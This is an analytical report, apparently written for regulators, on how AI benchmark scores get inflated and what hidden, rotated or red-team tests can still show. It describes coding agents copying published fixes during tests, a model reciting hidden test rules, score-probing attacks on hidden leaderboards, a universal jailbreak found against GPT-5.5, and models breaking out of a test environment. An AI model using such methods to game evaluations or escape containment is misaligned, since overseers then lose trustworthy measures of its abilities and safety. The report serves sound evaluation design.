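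Contamination, faulty questions and real progress all affected these scores, in different directions. Contamination raises them. In Cursor's test, looking up published fixes added 14 points, much less than one might expect from the 63% figure, because the model could solve most of those problems without the fix.

Faulty questions mostly lower scores, because their checks reject correct solutions, though for 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks OpenAI's reviewers most often complained that incomplete solutions could pass. Faults that lower scores can't explain a rise from 23% to 80%, but they do make scores near the top hard to interpret. If a regulator set a pass mark of 80%, a company that scored 79% could fairly object that the test had rejected correct answers.

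Real progress probably explains much of the rest. Even without access to the fixes, Opus 4.8 scored about 50 points higher than the best models did at the start, although the set-ups differed. Some of those 50 points may come from memorised solutions or training on similar tasks, but the published figures don't show how many.

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro after a shorter period. A rule reviewed every two years would have been too slow for either. However, both tests were central to commercial competition, and a safety test that few customers have heard of might last longer.

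### Changing familiar tasks

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so there should be no published fix for a model to find or remember.

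A model can still overfit to a particular set of tasks. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. One change requires lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and automatic checks to match.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, using the same 89 tasks and supporting software for both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models attempted each original task four times and each altered task twice. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error on each drop is about 8 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain either drop.

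The harder problem is that the altered tasks may be more difficult. If an unusual filename rule is easy to forget, any model would lose points on the new versions, whether or not it had learned the original tasks. Checking this would require giving both versions to human programmers or to a model that could not have seen DeepSWE, and Qin and colleagues did neither. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much familiarity with these tasks had raised the scores.

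The Artificial Analysis coding index has since dropped DeepSWE as well. Version 2.1 of the index combines three other benchmarks, according to *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. Regulators usually can't change their tests whenever they like, as a ranking firm can.

### Models that recite test questions

The main experiment in the same preprint, from November 2026, tests for contamination much earlier in training, in base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Qin and colleagues gave four base models several solved examples followed by a benchmark question, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. A base model tends to continue in the same format and make up further questions. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers, although none of this was in the prompt.

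The experiment covered 20 benchmarks and counted an output as a match only if it contained the whole question, all its answer options and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitalization and spacing. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that also worked didn't count.

The table shows the results for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The last two columns are averages over all 20 benchmarks.

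| Base model | HumanEval reproduced | OpenBookQA reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The complete matches are hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and copied a misprint, "examble". The other models serve as a control, because if the questions were easy to guess, all four would have produced them. That is roughly what happened with the WinoGrande benchmark, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs. A model that sees one sentence can often write the other, and each of the four matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of the set. Qin and colleagues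 don't treat those matches as evidence of a leak.

The last column of the table is less reliable because it counts every reproduced question as a wrong answer, although a good model would have solved many of them without having seen them. This moves ERNIE from first place to last. If it could have solved two thirds of those questions without having seen them, its average would be about 79.6, close to the other three models. The method can also make scores too high, since a model may have seen a question and not reproduce it. New questions would give a better estimate, but the experiment with base models didn't include any.

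This is one preprint, so other researchers should repeat the work before a regulator relies on its percentages. That should be fairly easy because the four models are public and anyone can compare their output with the test files. The basic finding, that some base models can recite large parts of public tests, already seems credible. The title's claim that leakage is accelerating is weaker, because four base models tested at one time can't show a trend. The argument for a trend depends more on signs that newer agents recall hidden test content.

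The experiment doesn't show that anybody leaked the questions on purpose, because the test files are on the web and careless data collection would pick them up. But two of the four models reproduced very little, so contamination on ERNIE's scale seems avoidable. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to run this check and report the result.

### Public safety tests

Regulators are more interested in safety than in coding, and China's rules already use banks of safety questions. The evidence from coding tests applies only partly to safety tests. Having the questions helps a developer on a refusal test, much as it does on a coding test. But on a test of dangerous knowledge, a low score is a pass, so a model that has memorised the answers does worse. A developer who wanted to pass that test would have to train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions.

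A public safety test can also mislead when no developer has tuned a model to pass it. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. Suppose a test of how well models recognise false medical claims has a pass mark of 80%. This year's models score 72%. Next year's models score 83% because they know more medicine, so they pass even though no developer has done extra work on safety.

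The new models that pass such a test are safer in one respect, since they repeat fewer falsehoods, and that should satisfy a regulator who cares only about false medical claims. But the regulator would be wrong to take the pass as evidence of safety in general, because a model that knows more medicine may also be more useful to a poisoner.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks that their designers defined in advance, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Such a rate ignores how often people make each kind of request. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, which looks like a small difference. But people make hateful or toxic requests more often, and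 Yu and colleagues estimate that in actual use the model answers about seven times as many of them as self-harm requests.

Safety benchmarks may also suffer from neglect, although the evidence is thin. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such benchmarks. Four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost and the lack of reward, and one had dropped planned improvements after never finding out whether anyone used the benchmark. The fifth updates his regularly and estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, because he thinks a question stops being useful once he has shared it.

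A sample of five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, can't show how common this is. Still, they named leaked data and saturation as their more immediate worries, even though Li and colleagues had tried to keep the conversation on how the meaning of harm changes over time. Those with industry jobs also said that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. A regulator who requires a well-known public safety test could therefore be choosing one that its authors no longer maintain and that the developer's own safety staff don't use.

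### What a fixed test can still do

Fixed tests are cheap to run, other laboratories can repeat them exactly, and every developer's result comes from the same questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private tests make independent checks harder, and that constantly changing tests make it difficult to follow progress over time. Anyone can also check public questions for faults. OpenAI and the LessWrong author could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks, whereas a company that failed a secret test because of a bad question might never learn the reason. There is also evidence that model rankings often survive years of repeated use of the same test.

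Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose another defence, which is to give every model the same task training before the test. They argue that this makes the comparison fair again because a model that has had little practice then catches up with one that has had a lot.

Giving every model the same practice before the test helps a regulator with a pass mark much less. In the CoEval experiment, training raised the small model's score from 53% to 74% on questions it had never seen. If the pass mark were 70%, the model would fail before the practice and pass after it. People will use the model that the company sells, so the regulator should normally care about the score before the practice. On a refusal test, giving every model the same refusal training could even do harm, because it would hide the difference between a developer who had already done that work and one who hadn't.

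Training models equally on similar questions also doesn't remove memorised answers. The small model would still score 100% on the 200 questions it had memorised, however much GPT-4o mini was trained.

Scoring models after extra training is more useful when testing for dangerous abilities in models whose weights anyone can download. Users can train such a model further, so its score after training is closer to what the regulator needs to know. A company could hardly object that the extra training was unrealistic, since a malicious user could do the same.

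A fixed public test works best as a first screen. A fail is still informative if the questions are sound, but the regulator should check a pass against new questions. For example, the regulator could give each model 400 of the public questions and 400 new ones of similar difficulty. If a model scores around 90% on the public questions and more than about 4 points lower on the new ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator has to keep the new questions secret until the test and write more for the next round.

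## Hidden and rotating question sets

A developer who never sees the questions can't train on them or write filter rules for them. But it usually sees its score, and every score reveals a little about the answers. The questions also have to stay secret during the test. That is difficult when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testing it means sending the developer the questions.

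### What a score gives away

Suppose a developer submits answers to a hidden test of 500 yes-or-no questions and gets back a percentage score. If the developer then changes one answer, resubmits, and the score rises by 0.2 points, the new answer is right. The organiser can stop this by rounding scores to whole percentages, but a more sophisticated attack still works.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which participants submit lists of answers to a website and see a score each time. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. If most of the kept lists answer "yes" to question 17, so does the final list. Each kept list is right slightly more often than a coin toss, and voting adds up these small advantages. The final list can score well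 above 50% without the attacker reading any of the questions.

With k submissions and n questions, the attack can inflate a score by an amount on the order of √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions doubles the gain and quadrupling the questions halves it. The attack works as long as reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n. For 500 questions that is 4.5 percentage points, so rounding scores to whole percentages doesn't prevent it. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attacker's final list of answers did much better than chance on those 4,000 but scored about 50% on the other 8,000.

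An honest developer also gets an inflated score if it tests several versions of a model and submits the best. Suppose 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, are scored on 500 questions. Each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is typically two standard deviations above the average, so the best variant scores about 74%. With k submissions and n questions, this gain is of order √(log k/n), so it grows much more slowly with k than the gain from the attack.

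| Questions | Submissions | Gain from picking the luckiest variant | Gain from the voting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27 | 4 points | 5 points |
| 500 | 100 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 12,000 | 27 | 0.8 points | 1 point |
| 12,000 | 100 | 1 point | 2 points |

These rough calculations assume that the variants have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, and that the attack on yes-or-no questions starts from random guesses. A long test and a limit on submissions each protect fairly well against both kinds of inflation. A regulator can impose such a limit more easily than a public leaderboard can.

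### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is the Ladder, a rule for what the organiser reports. If a new score beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, the organiser reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser reports the previous best again. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80%, the organiser would report a score of 81.2% as 80% and a score of 84.3% as 84%.

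An attacker who submits random lists now sees the same number nearly every time and can't tell which lists were slightly better than chance. With a margin of 2 points, a score can rise at most 50 times, so even thousands of replies contain little information. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test questions, the error of the reported best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses its submissions. When submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, √k grows tenfold, while log k only doubles. They also prove that no reporting rule can push the worst-case error below the order of √(log k/n), so some of the gain from luck always remains.

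The Ladder seems to do honest participants little harm. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on the contest website Kaggle, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences weren't statistically significant. However, the original competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay was a better test of the Ladder's drawbacks than of its benefits.

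*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the rule that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company could get extra accounts through its subsidiaries, or enter one model as several products, so a regulator would have to count submissions across the whole corporate group.

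Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would reveal even less. But a company that fails will reasonably ask why, and a detailed explanation reveals most of what the rule was meant to hide.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private models from Meta on Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4 in 2025, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Companies could test models privately and publish only the result they preferred. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released.

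It is less clear how much this raises a score. The researchers, many of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55%.

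Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is just chance. That is true, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a company that publishes the luckier of two copies benefits from that chance difference.

Arena's objection to the simulated gains is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, although more variants should bring a larger gain. Arena says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena has an interest in a low figure, but chance alone would produce a similar one. The luckiest of 50 equally good models, with 3,000 votes each, would gain roughly 14 points. If the variants differ in quality, the best may gain much more,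 but part of that gain reflects a better model.

Arena also says that the effect fades as people cast new votes. If a developer takes a compliance test only once, a lucky pass is never corrected. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. After a developer chooses its final version, a regulator could similarly retest that version on unused questions and count only the second result.

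Developers also use test results to choose prompts and other settings around a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing a shortlist of settings, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of questions into one part for choosing a setting and another for scoring it. In experiments that included eleven open models, reporting the score used to pick the winning setting could overstate performance and even change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

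### Why old benchmarks still rank models well

Several studies from 2019 found that popular benchmarks were still useful. If ordinary research were like the voting attack, the benchmarks would have become useless within a few years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, after almost ten years of heavy use, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new pictures, and the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones. If researchers had overfitted to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, because their makers had had the longest time to learn from earlier results. Recht and colleagues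 conclude that the new pictures were harder, and they could almost reproduce the old scores by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle divides each hidden test into a public part, whose scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners. A model that does better on the public part than on the private part has probably overfitted. Among the best submissions, the gap was typically less than one percentage point. In one contest, participants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public examples, and the public scores of the top tenth were about a point too high. A single attacker with that many submissions could have gained roughly 14 points on yes-or-no questions. The contests with larger gaps mostly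 had small or badly divided tests. One had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000, all from seven people.

Deliberate tuning to public scores does more damage. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth in the final one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, also reports some overfitting to public scores, so it uses the private ranking.

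The effect is generally small partly because models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. Similar models are lucky on the same questions, so a developer gains less by choosing the best scorer. If the 27 variants in the earlier example agreed 85% of the time, the best would score about 72.4% instead of 74%. Variants of a single model probably agree even more often.

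The October 2026 study *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* trained 36,000 models and found small gains from choosing settings on the test data, which fits this explanation. On its two image datasets, more than 40% of runs led to the same settings whether they were chosen on the test data or on separate data. Training on the test data is far more powerful than using it to choose settings. When the researchers trained models on it as a check, the models scored between 98.9% and 100%.

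### When the developer has to pass

These findings apply only partly to companies that must pass a test. Kaggle contestants had a strong reason not to overfit to the public score, because the private score decided who won. A company facing a compliance target has no later test to worry about unless the regulator adds one. The findings probably hold for a company that develops its model in the usual way and takes the hidden test once or twice. They are weak evidence about a company that has failed, has a product waiting for release, and is looking for the easiest way to gain two points.

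If the pass mark had been 80%, the model that ranked first on the old ImageNet test would have passed that test and failed the new one, even though it still ranked third there.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves, which is one of the main explanations for why benchmarks have lasted. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) shows that this habit protects a test much less when the test reports several criteria.

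Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first model has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. Someone who weights the tasks equally prefers the second model, someone who cares only about the first task prefers the first model, and someone who cares only about the second task prefers the third. With many possible weightings, many more submissions are the best so far under at least one of them, and each new "best" result gives the developer more information.

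Allouah and Duchi calculate how many questions a test needs to keep its errors below a fixed size as the number of submissions, k, grows. If the number of criteria stays the same, the number of questions must grow in proportion to log k. If the number of criteria grows with log k, the number of questions must grow with √k. An increase from 100 to 10,000 submissions would then require ten times as many questions, compared with twice as many when the number of criteria is fixed.

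They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. A developer of a language model can't submit a list of random answers, so they used routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two models. They submitted random routers and combined them by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the gap between the reused questions and the held-out ones averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks. When it saw the task scores of every router that no earlier one had beaten across the board, the gap averaged 8.4 points. (These are averages of near-worst cases, the 90th percentile on each benchmark.)

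The attack took 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than any regulator would need to allow. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, AILuminate covers twelve categories of hazard, and if the organiser of such a test reports each category separately, developers can see where their models are unsafe but can also tune toward the test more easily.

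If the regulator allows only a few official attempts on a long test, developers can learn little about the questions from their scores, but the questions can still leak in other ways.

### How hidden questions get out

The simplest way for a developer to get hidden questions is through its own interface, because anyone testing a model that runs only on the developer's servers has to send the prompts there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that companies that connect their models to Arena through their own interface can collect every prompt those models receive. It estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Companies that test more private variants also receive more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

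In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, increasing the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that scores on Arena itself would rise as much. That objection is fair, but the result is still relevant here because ArenaHard is closer than Arena to the kind of hidden set a regulator might use.

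A contract can forbid a developer from storing the test prompts, though an outsider can't easily check whether the developer complies. The test's organiser could instead run the model on its own computers, if the developer agrees to hand over the weights, or mix the test prompts into ordinary traffic from accounts the developer doesn't recognise.

Sometimes a developer holds the questions because it paid for them. FrontierMath is a private set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI funded much of the work and received most of the problems and solutions. This arrangement became widely known only around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and it kept some back for its own checks. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a company can raise its score without training on such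 problems by using them to choose among versions of a model.

The score on the held-back problems is more trustworthy but less precise. With only 50 problems, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

A model may also find the answers during the test, like the coding agents that copied published fixes. Keeping the questions secret beforehand doesn't prevent this if the answers are on the web or in files the model can read.

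Finally, a model may have learned the scoring rules. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks their work with tests they can't see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in those hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers changed a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

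Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. While working normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, they did so on 34 of 66 and 6 of 66 tasks, respectively. On a task to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

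An AI judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and some rules are easy to guess, such as vocal ranges, which are in many music textbooks. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two models and for obedience to a rule that the task contradicts. Training on the hidden tests seems the most likely explanation, though it is unknown how the tests might have reached the training data. Outside researchers were able to compare the model's statements with the tests, so the tests were presumably hidden only from the agent.

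### Which protection fails against which leak

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the protection that each one defeats. Their August 2026 taxonomy has five types.

| Type | What reaches the model | Protection that fails | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, even in paraphrase | Searching the training data for matching text | Keeping the question from the developer |
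| Derivative | The documents on which the question is based | Hiding the question | Controlling the sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Controlling the sources | Asking about events still undecided when training ended |
| Distributional | The typical pattern of the questions | Writing new questions after training ended | Comparing scores on original and altered questions |
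| Acquired | The answer, during the test | All measures that concern training data | Cutting off access to answers and reading the logs |

Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set stops only direct leaks. For example, researchers might write a secret test of medical genetics from published case reports. The questions are not in any model's training data, but the reports are probably in most large models' training data, so those models can reproduce the answers instead of working them out.

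Even direct leaks stop only if the organiser keeps the questions away from the developer. The developer gains access to them if the organiser sends them through the developer's interface, or hands them over because the developer paid for them. Cutting off network access can also fail to contain a very capable agent, as in July 2026, when models broke out of a test environment.

The taxonomy leaves out what developers learn from their scores. It is also hard to apply. When two people outside the design team used it to classify 29 documents, their median agreement was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about whether a category applied. None of the 41 documents in the wider study addressed all five types, so a regulator can't expect developers to report all five without being asked.

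AILuminate, which has equivalent practice and official sets, is an example of the distributional type. If an untuned model breaks the guidelines on 1% of the 12,000 practice prompts, it will normally break them on between about 0.75% and 1.25% of the official prompts, so the developer knows the model's approximate result before the official test.

If a developer trains on the practice prompts, the gap between the model's results on the practice and hidden prompts will show how much it has memorised, but not whether it has learned to recognise that style of prompt. To test for that, MLCommons or a regulator would need prompts written by people who had never seen either set.

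### Replacing the questions

Rotation limits how long a leaked question can distort scores, but writing new questions costs money. If an expert question costs $200 to write and check, a set of 500 costs $100,000, and replacing it every three months costs $400,000 a year. Simple safety prompts are much cheaper, perhaps $5 each, but a set of 12,000 would still cost $60,000 each time it was replaced.

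An organiser can save money by using fewer questions, but this makes scores less precise. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point with 12,000 questions and about 3 points with 400. A program can also generate new questions from templates for almost nothing, but a developer can then train on the templates.

New questions also have to be as hard as the old ones, or a model may pass one year and fail the next without having changed. Exam boards call adjusting for differences in difficulty equating. Matching difficulty is hard. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by copying the original procedures, models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it.

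One way to compare the difficulty of two question sets is to run the same old models on both. Suppose ten models whose weights haven't changed for years average 81% on last year's questions and 76% on this year's. The new set looks 5 points harder, so the regulator could lower the pass mark from 85% to 80%. This works only if the old models didn't train on last year's questions. If they did, their scores on that set would be too high, and the new set would seem harder than it is.

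A single correction may also be wrong for some models. On the new CIFAR-10 pictures in Recht and colleagues' study, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. A regulator that lowered the pass mark by the average drop of, say, 8 points would be far too lenient toward strong models. It should therefore equate the sets using models that score close to the pass mark.

AILuminate partly corrects for differences in difficulty between old and new prompts by comparing each system with a reference system, which will probably also break the guidelines more often if the new prompts are harder. But the top grade depends on a fixed violation rate, so even a small change in difficulty could decide which systems get it.

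Rotation also protects a test less when developers can retune their models and retake it before the questions change. If an organiser replaces its questions every January, a developer could take the test that month, collect the prompts through its own interface, and fine-tune its model in two weeks. The organiser would learn little from a retest in February, and the same questions would stay in use for another ten months. More frequent updates help, and a Chinese standard calls for monthly ones. But how many times a developer sees a question matters more than how often the questions change. A question that each developer sees only once can stay in use for a year, provided the developers don't share it with one another.

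A developer can still tune toward the pattern of the questions when the set is hidden and rotated. To prevent this, the organiser has to change the question writers, topics or format from time to time, which makes it harder to keep the test equally difficult.

### New versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, has made big changes to the format even though this makes scores harder to compare across versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions. By then the best models scored about 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but none reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

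On 3 September 2026, less than six months after the release, the foundation reported a higher score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The score alone can't show how much of the gain came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games. The foundation tests commercial models on a set that is only "semi-private", because it has to send the tasks to the companies' servers.

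The foundation published a second score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it remembers between steps. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies, and the 99.9% came from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. With a pass mark of 80%, GPT-6 Astra would have failed on the first harness and passed on the second, whether or not the questions were hidden.

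A rule that requires a hidden test should specify the harness, the number of attempts, and the tools the model may use, as well as the questions. A standard harness is fairer when companies compete for a good score. But on a test for dangerous abilities, the regulator should use the harness that gets the most out of the model, because people who want to misuse it will also look for the best available tools.

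## Open-ended red-teaming by experts

Red-team members decide what to try as they go, so there is no question set to leak. That should make it harder for developers to tune a model to pass red-teaming than to pass a hidden test. But the developer often decides who is on the team, how long they have, and which version of the model they test, and these choices can change the result as much as better safeguards would.

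### Free search and automated replay

According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, a red team imitates real attacks on a complete product and so goes beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone. An exercise that only replays known attacks amounts to a fixed-item test. A regulator can check for this by asking whether someone could have written out every attempt before the exercise began.

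Tests that replay known attacks lose their value as other fixed sets of questions do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models, reports results on a set of known attacks on a model's connections to outside services. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, while GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 1.000. It is good that these attacks no longer work, but the test is saturated, and a perfect score is little evidence of how a model would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet. On a set of stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910.

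Some tests fall between replay and free search. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security non-profit FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. The experts added some judgement, but a developer can look up every technique and train against it.

OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to invent new attacks rather than replay a fixed list. However, OpenAI owns GPT-Red and can run it as often as it likes, so each attempt takes little effort and returns plenty of feedback. A model that withstands GPT-Red may be safer in general, or it may only have adapted to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. To find out which, a regulator would need testers who had never worked with GPT-Red.

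### Six hours on GPT-5.5

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with about 100 employees, tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking. OpenAI gives the institute access under a voluntary agreement. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

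According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that GPT-5.5 was supposed to refuse, and the testers were free to look for any way around the safeguards. They wanted a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across a range of forbidden requests. In six hours they found one that worked on every request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with several steps.

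The institute shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after this exercise. But The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The exercise therefore showed that an earlier version of the safeguards had failed, but not whether the version customers received was any better.

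Testers sometimes get much more access than ordinary users. CyberScoop reports that for an exercise on biological misuse between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unpublished prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without the usual protections. This kind of access lets testers study one layer of defence at a time and check whether an answer they extract is as good as the unprotected model's.

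### How little the exercises have in common

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming involves. Some organisations recruited experts in fields such as national security or medicine, others used paid crowdworkers or visitors to a hacker conference, and others had language models attack themselves. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, while people in the crowdsourced ones spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

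The goals also varied, from finding specific national security dangers to finding any "harmful" behaviour. Examples of the failures were published in only three of the six cases, and nobody published the full cost. Every exercise found problems, including some that more systematic tests had apparently missed, but no company withheld its model as a result.

These were cases with public reports, so companies may have done more careful work in private. Feffer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every risk "verges on security theater". They proposed questions for organisers to answer, such as which version the team tests, what resources it has, what would count as success, and who will see the report.

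Some of this has improved since 2024. Government institutes now test many leading models, often before release, and sometimes publish how long an attack took to develop. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by specialised chips) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Concern about models' abilities has also begun to affect releases. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws, rather than that its safeguards were weak.

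Expert red-teaming still has no common procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between British and American testing, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Their objection is reasonable, since a company can hardly aim for a standard that differs between countries. But a standard procedure would also let developers know what to prepare for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the exercises are also too narrow, concentrating on technical flaws in models and neglecting lessons from the older practice of red-teaming in computer security.

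### Can a developer tune toward a free search?

Red-teaming may resist tuning because developers have no list of questions to train on. A developer preparing for six chemists has to guess what they will ask. But every exercise produces a record that developers can train on later. After an early exercise on Claude, Anthropic published 38,961 attacks to help others test their models. OpenAI built one of the fixed tests in the GPT-5.6 system card from attacks its red teams had used. If the same experts test each new model with the same approaches, the developer can train on their earlier conversations and be ready for much of what they try.

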